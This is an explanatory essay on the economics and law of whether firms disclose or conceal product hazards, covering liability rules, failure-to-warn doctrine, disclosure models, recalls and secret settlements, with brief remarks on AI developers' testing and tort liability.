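# Whether firms disclose or conceal the risks they discover, and how liability rules affect the choice

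## The choices a firm has after finding a hazard

Companies often learn of a danger in their products before customers or regulators do, because they run the tests and receive the complaints. Hazard information is what a firm knows or suspects about the harm its product may cause. Economists and legal scholars study what firms do with this information, and how liability rules (the rules that settle who pays when a product injures someone) raise or lower the cost of disclosing it. Companies that build artificial intelligence now face the same choice when they test their models for dangerous abilities and decide what to publish.

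A firm with reason to worry about a product can do four things. It can warn the people at risk. It can fix the hazard by changing the design or repairing units already sold. It can stay silent and keep selling. Or it can stop investigating, for instance by cancelling a follow-up study, so that it never confirms its suspicion. Firms also combine these options, as when a manufacturer fixes the hazard in next year's model without warning owners of the old one.

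### Who pays for the harm

Under the rule economists call no liability, the injured person bears the loss. Under strict liability, the firm pays for harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. American product law mixes the rules. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum 2010) describes strict liability as typical for manufacturing defects, such as a mouse in a soft-drink bottle, and negligence as the main approach to bad designs and inadequate warnings.

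*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the simplest economic model, in which strict liability and negligence work equally well. A firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p(x)* falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society does best when the firm spends *x\**, the amount that minimizes the total *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable firm pays *h* whenever an accident happens, so its expected costs equal this total and it chooses *x\**. A firm under negligence also chooses *x\** if the courts set the legal standard there, since spending less would make it liable and spending more would gain it nothing.

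A court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care the firm should have taken and how much it did take, which requires knowledge of a risk the firm may be hiding. Judge Learned Hand provided the usual shorthand for this calculation. As *legal theory*, a Harvard web page on law and economics, explains it, a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

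Liability matters less when the people harmed are the firm's own customers and know the risk. In Daughety and Reinganum's idealised market, buyers know the risk as well as the seller does, and they reduce what they will pay by the losses they expect to bear. The firm therefore bears the cost of a dangerous product through its price, and takes proper care even without liability. Concealment prevents this, because buyers cannot deduct for a risk they don't know about. Prices protect bystanders even less. A pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes did not buy the car, so the manufacturer would have little reason to count her injuries even if car buyers were fully informed. The line between customers and bystanders can blur, as in Daughety and Reinganum's example of a smoker whose family breathes the smoke at home.

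### A $4 million hazard

Suppose a firm has found a hazard in a product already on the market. The hazard will cause $4m of future harm if the firm does nothing. A fix would cost $1m and prevent all of that harm, leaving society $3m better off.

The victims, however, may never connect their injuries with the product, or may fail to prove the connection. Suppose the tracing probability, the chance that someone links the harm to the firm and makes it pay, is 20%. Silence then costs the firm 20% of $4m, or $0.8m on average. The fix costs $1m, so a firm that counts only its own money stays silent, which saves it $0.2m on average but allows $4m of harm.

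Certain tracing reverses the choice, because silence now costs $4m and the fix still costs $1m. The tipping point lies at 25%, where expected damages equal the price of the fix. (The example leaves out lawyers' fees, lost sales and the consciences of managers, any of which could move that point.)

The firm would owe the same sum under negligence as under strict liability. It knows of the hazard, and Hand's test plainly requires it to spend $1m to prevent $4m of harm, so a court that heard the case would find the silent firm negligent. The firm stays silent under either rule because there is an 80% chance that it never has to pay.

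Shavell's textbook remedy is that courts should multiply damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the injurer pays. If there is a 20% chance that the harm is traced to the firm, the multiplier is five, the award becomes $20m, and the firm's expected payment returns to $4m. Courts can provide this increase through punitive damages, which are money awarded beyond the victim's loss.

Tracing harm to a firm may be especially hard with AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Developers, the firms that adapt their models, and users may also have all contributed to the harm, which makes it harder to attribute to any one of them.

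Even perfect tracing does little to deter a firm too poor to pay damages, which lawyers call judgment-proof. Shavell considers the problem substantial because firms often cause harm well beyond their assets. Suppose the tracing probability is 30%. A rich firm expects silence to cost it $1.2m, more than the fix would, so it pays for the fix. A firm with only $3m in assets can lose no more than that, so it expects silence to cost $0.9m and keeps quiet. Multiplying damages would not change its decision, because at 20% tracing, even a $20m award would cost it only $0.6m in expectation. Shavell lists other kinds of remedy, including safety regulation, criminal liability and minimum asset requirements. Large AI companies are rich, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a catastrophe could produce damages greater than the responsible company's entire value, and the threat of a lawsuit gives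 a company no financial reason to guard against the part it could never pay.

### What the firm knew

People injured after a firm stays silent about a hazard commonly sue for failure to warn, claiming that the firm did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about. California has two versions of the claim. In the negligence version, set out in the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), the injured person must prove that the firm knew or reasonably should have known of the danger, and that a reasonable manufacturer would have warned of it. The strict-liability version, in the Council's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), does not require proof of what a reasonable manufacturer would have done, but it still requires proof that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the firm sold the product.

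That requirement comes from *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), a California Supreme Court case about asbestos. Carl Anderson, an electrician, had worked around asbestos insulation at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976 and said it had given him lung disease. The manufacturers wanted to show that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the material. The court let them, reasoning that a firm cannot warn of something unknowable and that strict liability was never meant to turn manufacturers into insurers.

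The judges distinguished negligent failure to warn from strict liability for failure to warn. A firm whose own tests contradict the scientific consensus might reasonably decide not to warn, and so escape a negligence claim, but it would still be strictly liable if scientists knew of the danger. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the difference often mattered little in practice, since both claims depend on what the firm knew or could have known. For the same reason, strict liability for failure to warn is weaker than the pure strict liability in economists' models, where the firm pays regardless of what it knew.

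These duties can also protect bystanders. One of the decisions behind the Judicial Council of California's negligence instruction extends the duty beyond a product's users to people endangered by its probable use. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly read the general law as requiring AI developers to take reasonable care toward everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk.

A good deal of hazard information arrives only after the product has left the factory. Most American states now impose some duty to warn of dangers that come to light after sale, according to Lens (2014), in *Warning*. The usual formulation comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) quotes. Whether a reasonable seller would send out a warning depends on four conditions:

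- the seller is aware, or ought to be, of a substantial risk that the product will hurt someone or damage property;
- the seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
- a warning can reach those people, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

*Jenks* also shows how a firm's files become evidence. Roderick Jenks was badly hurt in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car made by Textron. In 2003, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had written to Textron, asking it to put a warning on the back of its cars. The company's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the letter on within the firm. Textron began putting warnings there in 2008. The court predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would recognise the post-sale duty,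 and allowed the plaintiffs to present this history, including the letter, at trial.

Minnesota's highest court, in *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), found that the maker of a motor inside a ventilator had no post-sale duty to warn the ventilator's users of a possible fire hazard. Lens objects that basing this duty on a test of reasonable cost will mostly impose it on small manufacturers, because they have fewer customers to find and can warn them more cheaply.

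States divide more sharply over whether a firm must also fix what it has sold. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), a jury may find a firm negligent for failing to recall or retrofit a product if a reasonable manufacturer would have done so. The legal blogger Bexis (2024) describes a 2010 case about a lift truck in which New York's highest court refused to create any such duty.

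### The firm that never looked

If liability depends on what a firm knew or could have known, a firm that suspects a hazard may do better not to investigate. The firm with the $4m hazard could cancel the study that would have revealed it. In a negligence case, it would then owe nothing unless the court found that it should have discovered the risk, in which case its expected payment would again be $0.8m. Under pure strict liability, the firm expects to pay $0.8m with or without the study, because the hazard causes harm whether or not anyone has studied it.

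| The firm's expected cost | Negligence, 20% tracing | Negligence, certain tracing | Pure strict liability, 20% tracing | Pure strict liability, certain tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the hazard and fixes it | $1m | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Finds the hazard and stays silent | $0.8m | $4m | $0.8m | $4m |
| Never looks, and the court holds the risk undiscoverable | $0 | $0 | $0.8m | $4m |

Under negligence, better tracing does not affect a firm that never looked for hazards. It only raises the expected costs of a firm that looked and found one. Strict liability removes the advantage of not knowing. But when the chance of tracing is only 20%, the firm still has no reason to look, because it would not fix a hazard it found. It gains from looking only if tracing is likely enough to make the fix worthwhile.

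*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) is the standard analysis of this problem, and *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) summarises its results. A potential injurer can pay a fixed cost, such as for laboratory tests, to learn whether an activity is dangerous. Strict liability leads the injurer to investigate and take care to the right degree. A negligence rule does the same only if courts judge the decision to investigate as well as the care taken, or require the care that would have been right for someone who had investigated properly. If courts judge the injurer by what it actually knew, the rule does not give it the right incentive to investigate.

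Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, concludes from work of this kind that courts should excuse only risks that were too expensive to foresee. Existing law partly follows this rule. The Judicial Council of California notes that the state's courts presume a manufacturer has an expert's knowledge of its field and keeps up with new discoveries, so a firm cannot plead ignorance of the published science. The presumption helps much less when only a test the firm never ran would have revealed the danger. New products are the most likely to carry such dangers because outsiders have had little time to study them.

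People have long disagreed about how far liability for unknown risks should extend. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that while *Anderson* was pending, business groups argued that a ruling for the worker would discourage new products, and trial lawyers answered that it would encourage more safety research. The economic models do not settle this dispute. Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence can make firms investigate too much, because a firm that learns how to meet the standard escapes all liability. Goeschl and Pfrommer show that where a technology's risks emerge only through use, a well-designed negligence rule can work better than strict liability, which may deter the early users whose experience would have taught others about the risks.

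*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) studies injurers that dislike risk and can buy insurance. A firm that has not investigated its activity can insure against both an accident and the possibility that the activity is the dangerous kind, while a firm that investigates first must pay a price that reflects what it learned. Under either liability rule, the firm can therefore be better off not knowing.

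Economic models can show whether each liability rule encourages a firm to disclose a hazard or conceal it, but not how strong the effect is. Evidence of its strength comes from experiments that put people in the firm's position, court records of companies that knew of a hazard, and statistical studies of what happened when the law required or protected disclosure. The record for AI developers is shorter and consists mostly of their own publications and a few incidents that became public.

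## Models of disclosure before sale

The firm with the $4m hazard had already sold its product, so it had only the courts to worry about. A firm that finds a hazard before sale must also consider its buyers, who see its test results only if it publishes them and may suspect a hazard if it does not. Economists have studied how far this suspicion makes firms disclose without a legal duty, and whether such a duty would discourage testing.

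### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes. A box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may print it on the label or leave the label blank, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to what he wrote. Suppose he promises at least six apples. Buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with a blank label is empty.

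If all firms kept quiet about their safety records, buyers would treat them alike, and the safest firm would gain by publishing its record. Buyers would then expect worse records, on average, from the firms still silent, which would give the next safest a reason to publish, and so on until every firm but the worst had disclosed. Economists call this process unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever he conceals, so he discloses everything that matters. In a variant, the buyer can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported.

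Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, a law requiring it brings no benefit. He thought such a law could even do harm, because sellers who fear being sued over an omitted fact will bury the important facts among irrelevant ones. But he told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly.

### When silence is ambiguous

Unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller has information about the risk. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model could, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he did not explore the case where the buyer cannot. The economist Ronald Dye took up that case in 1985. In his model, which *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises, a sender, such as a seller, may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none, so a sender with bad evidence can pretend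 to have none. Product testing fits this model well, because outsiders cannot distinguish a firm that never ran a long-term toxicity study from one that ran it and concealed the results.

Unravelling can stop for other reasons. If disclosure is expensive, firms with poor results stay silent to save money, though *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that the cost has to exceed what the firm would gain by disclosing. Sellers can also conceal information when buyers have few options, according to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022). Someone deciding only whether to buy a product does not respond to every small difference in quality, so a seller can describe mediocre and good results in the same vague terms, as long as the buyer would still buy without knowing which they were. Unravelling also depends on buyers following the reasoning, and economists have tested in laboratory experiments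 whether they do.

### Mandatory and voluntary disclosure

When a firm says nothing about a product's risks, buyers can't tell whether it has not tested the product or is hiding the result. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) asked how this ambiguity affects a firm's decision to test. In their model, each firm is the only seller of its product and does not know the harm *h* that the product causes unless it pays for a test, which costs some firms more than others. Buyers know how likely each level of harm is, but not whether a particular firm has tested. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that firms are not liable for harm.

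Under mandatory disclosure, a firm must reveal the findings it has, good or bad. Buyers can then infer that a silent firm has not tested, and they expect its product to do the average harm, *E(h)*. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm may keep its findings to itself, so the silent firms include some that never tested and some that are hiding bad results. Let *q* be the share of silent firms that never tested, and *s* the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm. Then

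*s = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × E(h | h ≥ s)*

where the last term is the average harm among products whose harm is at least *s*. A firm that has tested publishes its result if *h* is below *s* and otherwise says nothing. Because some silent firms are hiding bad results, *s* is higher than *E(h)*. The concealers benefit from the company of firms that never looked, and those firms suffer for it, since buyers think their products more dangerous than they are on average.

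A firm earns profit *π(h)* when buyers expect harm *h*. Under mandatory disclosure, the value of testing is the average of *π(h)* minus *π(E(h))*. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that gets a bad result stays silent and earns *π(s)*, where *s* is the harm buyers expect from a silent firm. It would have earned the same without testing, so a bad result adds nothing to its profit. A firm that gets a good result discloses it and earns *π(h)* instead of *π(s)*. The value of testing is therefore this extra profit multiplied by the chance of a good result.

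Suppose buyers' values for the product are spread evenly from $0 to $10, production is free, and the product is equally likely to cause $0 or $4 of harm. A firm that charges *p* sells to a fraction (10 − *h* − *p*)/10 of potential buyers, where *h* is the harm they expect. Its most profitable price is (10 − *h*)/2, which earns it (10 − *h*)²/40 per potential buyer. This profit is $2.50 if buyers know the product is harmless, $0.90 if they know it does $4 of harm, and $1.60 if they expect the average harm of $2.

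With mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $1.70 on average, so testing is worth $0.10 to it. The firm gains because it can charge $5 for a harmless product and $3 for a harmful one, instead of $4 for one whose risk is unknown. For society, the information is worth $0.20 if the product sells at cost. Half of this comes from people who buy once they learn the product is harmless, and half from people who avoid a product whose harm exceeds its value to them. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the firm's gain is exactly half of society's whenever demand is a straight line, as it is here. A firm will therefore not run a test that costs $0.15, even though the information could be worth $0.20 to society.

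Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of firms test. Half of those get a bad result and hide it, so a third of silent firms are concealing harm of $4 and the rest never tested. Buyers therefore expect harm of about $2.67 from a silent firm, and the firm earns about $1.34.

| Profit per potential buyer, before the cost of testing | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure, half of firms test |
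|---|---|---|
| Tested, harmless | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Tested, harm of $4 | $0.90 | $1.34 |
| Never tested | $1.60 | $1.34 |
| Value of testing to the firm | $0.10 | $0.58 |

Testing is worth $0.48 more to the firm than under mandatory disclosure. About $0.22 of this comes from the chance to hide a bad result. The other $0.26 arises because buyers suspect untested firms of hiding bad results, which lowers those firms' profits and makes staying untested less attractive. The value of testing also depends on how many other firms test. It would be $0.45 if hardly any did and $0.80 if nearly all did, because buyers are more suspicious of a silent firm when few firms are untested. At the upper end, buyers assume a silent firm has the worst possible result, and unravelling is complete.

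More testing can be wasteful. Suppose half of firms can test for $0.30 and the other half only for $1. Neither kind tests under mandatory disclosure, but the first kind does under voluntary disclosure, spending $0.30 on information that would be worth at most $0.20 even if everyone saw it. Counting buyers' gains, firms' profits and the cost of the tests, society gets $2.40 per potential buyer under mandatory disclosure and $2.30 under voluntary disclosure. The average firm also earns less under voluntary disclosure. A firm hiding a bad result charges about $3.67, and over a third of its buyers would have been better off without the product.

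With other numbers, voluntary disclosure is better. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, nine-tenths of buyers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7. The harm has a 25% chance of being 4 and is otherwise 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half of firms and 1 for the other half. If firms must publish their results, none test, and only the buyers who value the product at 7 buy it. If firms can hide bad results, those with cheap tests run them. A quarter of these firms find and announce the lower harm, which leads the other buyers to purchase too. Social welfare is 0.163, compared with 0.150 under mandatory disclosure. If the chance of the lower harm is instead 80%, the same firms test under either rule, so the only effect of voluntary disclosure is to let them conceal bad results. Welfare is then 0.79 with mandatory disclosure and 0.70 with voluntary disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell could not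 find a simple condition for determining which rule is better.

Their comparison leaves out some of the value of testing because firms in the model use a test result only to set a price and decide what to publish, not to redesign the product. If a finding led to a cheap fix, the extra testing under voluntary disclosure would be worth more. The model also leaves out bystanders, so hiding a result harms only customers.

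Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can, at least sometimes, find out whether a firm is hiding test results. They justify this assumption by noting that the state, unlike a private auditor, can issue subpoenas and compel testimony. If the state could also dictate how much firms test, mandatory disclosure would be the better rule, because the duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. Regulators dictate only some of the testing firms do. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

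### Disclosure when firms are liable

A negligence rule changes little in this model. A firm that takes the care the law requires owes nothing, so every firm takes that care and buyers bear the remaining harm. Buyers want to know about that harm as much as they would without liability, and either disclosure rule can be better.

This result covers negligence in making the product but not failure to warn, where the wrong is the firm's silence. Choi and Spier (2023) study liability for silence in a different market, where an entrepreneur raises money from investors who can later sue over what the entrepreneur withheld. Without liability, entrepreneurs withhold too much information. But damages are worth less to these investors than to an injured customer, because they own part of the company that pays them.

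Under strict liability, Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure makes no difference. Buyers know that the firm will compensate them in full, so the risk does not matter to them. The firm pays for the harm, so it builds the expected damages into its price. In the example above, it would charge $5 for the harmless product, $7 for the harmful one and $6 if it had not tested. It would sell to 50%, 30% and 40% of potential buyers, as under mandatory disclosure. Testing would again be worth $0.10 to the firm.

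Grossman had reached a similar result for warranties. A buyer with a full warranty against breakdown does not care how likely a breakdown is, and buyers are as suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty as of one who leaves a label blank. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often, noting for example that he could not buy theft insurance from the seller of a burglar alarm.

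The result for strict liability depends on full compensation, which buyers often don't receive. Suppose the tracing probability is 20%, so that the firm expects to pay a fifth of the harm and buyers bear the rest, and that half of firms test, as before. A firm that knows its product does $4 of harm would earn $0.90 by disclosing it, but about $1.24 by keeping quiet and charging the same price as an untested firm. The disclosure rule matters again because buyers bear most of a loss that they cannot see. The same problem arises when a firm is too poor to pay its damages, even if the harm is certain to be traced to it, or when money cannot fully compensate for the injury.

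Publishing a finding may also help victims connect their injuries with the product. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a strictly liable firm always pays, so publication does not increase its liability in this way. But if victims have a 20% chance of tracing an injury to the product, the firm expects to pay $0.80 for each harmful unit it sells. If publication raised that chance to 40%, it would expect to pay $1.60. Incomplete tracing can therefore give a firm a reason to hide bad results from victims as well as from buyers.

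Polinsky and Shavell also briefly consider buyers who can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals. Fully compensated buyers would take too little care, so the law needs to deny damages to those who were careless. The firm then wants to reveal even bad results, because careful customers have fewer accidents for it to pay for, and it can limit its advice to precautions that are worth the inconvenience. This is the model's most encouraging result for disclosure, but the firm has less reason to disclose if it expects to pay for only a fifth of the accidents.

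The model fits bystanders least well. They may be able to avoid a danger they know about, but a warning aimed at customers may never reach them. Mandatory publication could help them even when every customer is fully insured.

Strict liability can also distort testing when nobody could have known of a harm until the first customers suffered it. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee finds that the seller has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can drop or try to fix a harmful product before the public notices. The seller also has a reason to test too little, because a whistleblower might leak a bad result.

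### Prices as signals of safety

In Polinsky and Shavell's model without liability, safe and dangerous products cost the same to make, so buyers can't infer safety from a silent firm's price. In Daughety and Reinganum's *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (2006), the costs differ. The firm knows whether its product is the safer or the riskier kind, and can either pay an outside body to verify this or let buyers infer it from the price. The firm is strictly liable, but buyers still bear part of the loss because they have legal costs and may fail to prove what caused the injury.

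A safer product costs more to make but leads to fewer payouts, so it costs the firm more overall if the firm pays for little of the harm. Suppose the safer product costs $1 to make and the riskier one costs nothing. After allowing for expected harm, the buyer willing to pay the most would pay $10 for the safer product and $8 for the riskier one. If buyers could tell the two apart, the firm would charge $5.50 for the safer product and earn about $2.03 per potential buyer, or charge $4 for the riskier one and earn $1.60.

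When buyers cannot tell which product is safer, a firm with the riskier product would gain by copying the $5.50 price. To prevent this, the firm with the safer product raises its price to $8, at which only a fifth of potential buyers purchase. The riskier firm would earn $1.60 at that price, no more than it makes by charging $4, so buyers can infer that a product priced at $8 is the safer one. The safer firm now earns $1.40, less than the riskier firm, and would pay up to about $0.63 to have its safety verified instead.

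Buyers would gain a further $0.81 from verification, because the price would fall back to $5.50. If verification costs $1, verifying the safer product is worthwhile overall, but the firm will not pay for it. Mandatory disclosure can help, but only if most products are of the safer kind, because it also makes firms with riskier products pay for verification that benefits no one. It can also encourage firms to develop safer products. If verification costs $0.50, a firm with a safer product would buy it voluntarily and earn about $1.53, which is less than the $1.60 it would earn from a riskier product without verification. If verification were mandatory for both, the riskier product would earn only $1.10, so the safer one would be more profitable.

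When liability is heavy, a low price signals safety instead of a high one. Suppose damages and legal costs now come to $1.50 for each unit of the riskier product, and its buyers expect to bear $1 of loss themselves, so the most any of them would pay is $9. The safer product then costs the firm less to sell. The firm signals its safety by cutting the price to $3.75, which a firm with the riskier product could not profitably match. Verified disclosure would let the firm raise its price back to $5.50. It would gain about $0.31, but buyers would lose about $0.94, so disclosure would make society worse off even if it cost nothing.

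This result arises because a monopolist normally charges too much and signalling pushes the price down, so it is not a general case against disclosure. It also requires buyers to know a good deal about the firm's costs. A high price suggests a safe product if the firm pays for little of the harm and a dangerous one if it pays for most of it, and few shoppers know which applies. Daughety and Reinganum note that a strictly liable firm may still pay little because victims do not sue, cannot prove causation, or face caps on damages. Their case for mandatory disclosure is stronger where this happens.

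They also add a few naive buyers, who understand a disclosure but infer nothing from price when the firm stays silent. If these buyers assume that the product is safe, firms of both kinds earn more and have less reason to disclose. In the low-liability example, if a tenth of buyers were such optimists, profit from the riskier product would rise from $1.60 to about $1.68. The firm selling it would then gain less by copying the safer product's price, so the firm with the safer product could signal safety with a slightly lower price, and its profit would rise from $1.40 to about $1.47. Naive pessimists, who assume that a silent firm's product is risky, lower the profit from the safer product but don't change the profit from the riskier one, so the firm with the safer product has more to gain from verification.

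### Penalties that depend on testing

A court could also base the penalty on how thoroughly a firm investigated before launch. Poggi and Strulovici (2020) analyse this idea in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*. They begin with the Californian litigation over lead paint, in which the court held manufacturers responsible for damage from before the 1978 ban because they knew or should have known of the danger. A court may struggle to establish what a firm privately believed decades ago, but Poggi and Strulovici suggest that it can more easily judge how well the firm researched the risk.

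In one model, a firm starts with a private suspicion about its product and can pay to gather evidence for as long as it likes before launching or abandoning the product. The evidence is noisy, so the firm grows confident only gradually. If the product turns out to be dangerous, the firm pays a penalty that is capped below the full harm.

Suppose a launch would bring the firm $10m and society $20m, a dangerous product would do $200m of harm, and the firm can pay at most $40m. Without further testing, launching is worthwhile for the firm if the chance that the product is dangerous is below 25%, but worthwhile for society only if that chance is below 10%. Poggi and Strulovici prove that in cases like this, the firm launches on too little evidence even if the court always imposes the maximum penalty.

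The court cannot raise the penalty for a reckless firm above the cap, but it can lower the penalty for a careful one. If harm occurred, a firm that launched with little evidence of safety might pay the full $40m, while one with strong evidence might pay $25m. This discount gives firms a reason to keep testing. Poggi and Strulovici show that such a schedule can lead a firm to meet the standard of evidence that society would choose, although the discount might have to become a subsidy. Firms do not have to disclose their suspicions in advance, and those with the greatest suspicions gather the most evidence before they launch. This pattern may not hold if the state charges firms whether or not harm occurs.

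The scheme resembles a negligence rule with degrees of fault, and it could reduce the advantage of not investigating risks. But it depends on the court seeing, after the accident, all the evidence the firm had at launch. A firm that could destroy its worst study and keep its best would receive a discount it did not qualify for.

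## Models of recalls, secret settlements and leaks

Now suppose the firm in the $4m example has sold its product for years and has already caused $6m of harm, which almost nobody has traced to the product. A recall would still cost $1m and prevent the $4m of future harm. But past victims would also learn what had hurt them, which might raise the probability that harm is traced to the firm from 20% to 90%. Staying silent costs the firm 20% of $10m, or $2m on average. A recall costs it $1m plus 90% of $6m, or $6.4m on average. The recall would leave society $3m better off and the firm $4.4m worse off.

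### Recalls as confessions

Ben-Shahar analysed this problem in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (2005), shortly after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx. He also points to Baycol, a cholesterol drug whose label already warned of the risk. Nobody had sued over the drug before Bayer recalled it in 2001, but close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year.

In his model, a firm sells a product that everyone thinks is safe, and later receives private information that it may be harmful. Let *q* be the probability that it is harmful, *H* the harm to each user if so, and *V* the product's value to a user, which is also its price. For every unit the firm could still sell, it has already sold *α* units. If the firm keeps selling, people who are hurt have a chance *π* of collecting damages. If it recalls the product, everyone treats the recall as an admission,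 and all the earlier buyers who were hurt collect. The firm recalls the product only if

*V < qH[π − α(1 − π)]*

whereas society would want a recall whenever *V < qπH*. The term *α(1 − π)* reflects the extra liability for past sales that a recall sets off. Since a recall cannot undo past harm, this liability should not affect the decision, but the firm incurs it only by recalling. If victims and courts knew everything the firm knew, it would owe the same for past sales either way, and strict liability would lead it to recall the product exactly when it should.

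Heavier damages can therefore make recalls rarer. In the example, doubling all damages would raise the cost of silence from $2m to $4m and the cost of a recall from $6.4m to $11.8m. Heavier damages favour a recall only if past harm is below about $1.14m, because above that the firm expects to pay more in damages if it recalls the product than if it stays silent.

They can also delay recalls. Each further $1m of past harm makes a recall $0.7m less attractive relative to silence, so a firm that hesitates has less incentive to recall the product later. The California Supreme Court assumed the opposite in a 1974 case, reasoning that a firm's growing exposure would prompt it to act. Ben-Shahar replies that this would be true only if a recall did not increase the firm's liability for past harm.

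Suppose the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the hazard is real. A study that settled the question would be worth $0.5m to society, because half the time it would avoid a needless $1m recall. It would be worth nothing to the firm, which would stay silent whatever the result. New Jersey's highest court expected liability for risks discovered after sale to encourage safety research. It does so in Shavell's model, but in that model the firm always pays for the harm it causes.

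Ben-Shahar's main remedies reduce what a firm that recalls a product pays for past harm. Courts could discount the damages. They could exclude the recall as evidence of a defect, as Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have adopted, already requires for safety measures taken after an accident. Or a federal agency's approval of the product could shield the firm from suits over units it sold before it learned of the hazard. The table applies these ideas to the example.

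| | Cost of silence | Cost of recall |
|---|---|---|
| A recall raises tracing from 20% to 90% | $2m | $6.4m |
| The same, with all damages doubled | $4m | $11.8m |
| The evidence rule keeps tracing at 20% after a recall | $2m | $2.2m |
| No liability for past harm, with or without a recall | $0.8m | $1m |
| No liability for past harm, but only if the firm recalls | $2m | $1m |
| Courts cut damages for past harm by 85% after a recall | $2m | $1.81m |

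Even a perfect evidence rule leaves the firm slightly better off staying silent, because it still expects to pay for only a fifth of the future harm. In practice the rule would achieve less, since a recall alerts victims and their lawyers, who can then look for other evidence. A general shield against past claims also leaves the firm better off silent, unless the discount is very large. A smaller discount leads the firm to recall only if the shield is a safe harbour, reserved for firms that recall.

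In Ben-Shahar's model, the evidence rule and the shield work perfectly because *π* is the share of injuries that the product caused. A heart attack, for example, may come from a drug or from something else. A firm pays the right amount if it pays for the fraction of heart attacks its drug caused, but after a recall it also pays for heart attacks the drug didn't cause, so he concludes that liability is already too high. If the 20% instead means that most genuine victims never sue, the silent firm pays too little.

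He considers this possibility and still prefers to cut damages after a recall, by more than before. Multiplying damages for every firm would widen the gap between silence and recall, as the table shows for doubling. Multiplying them only for silent firms would narrow the gap, but courts would have to determine which firms had hidden a risk and when they learned of it.

With an 85% discount on damages, people already hurt would collect about $0.8m of their $6m loss, compared with $1.2m if the firm had stayed silent and $5.4m after a recall with full damages. Future buyers would avoid $4m of harm, so victims as a whole gain if the discount leads the firm to recall the product. If the firm would have recalled it anyway, perhaps because a regulator insisted, the discount costs the injured $4.6m and prevents no harm. Ben-Shahar accepts that in his model compensation falls by more than harm does,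 but he argues that late recalls are also bad for consumers, who pay for them through higher prices and lose useful products that firms decide not to launch.

The model assumes that courts cannot verify what the firm knew, and that judge-made law imposes no duty to recall. The second assumption fits Kentucky and Kansas, whose high courts have left recalls to regulators, as Bexis describes, but not California, where juries can find a firm negligent for failing to recall a product. Staying silent would cost a firm more wherever a court could establish from its files that it knew of the hazard.

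### Secret settlements

A firm that stays silent must still deal with the few victims who trace their injuries to it. If the first such victim went public and raised the tracing probability to 90%, staying silent would cost the firm $9m, so it would recall the product for $6.4m instead. If she kept quiet, its expected costs would remain $2m. The firm would therefore be willing to pay her up to $4.4m on top of what it owes her, and she may well accept a share of that sum in return for a promise of secrecy. Other victims and future buyers have no say in the agreement.

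Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Secrecy and Safety*, modeled how secret settlements affect product safety. In their model, a firm acquires a production process, sells the product and learns from complaints how dangerous the product is. The firm then either keeps the process for a second round of sales or pays to replace it with a new one of unknown safety. If settlements are secret, victims cannot share evidence, so fewer of them can prove their cases. Buyers in the second round also cannot see how many people the product hurt in the first.

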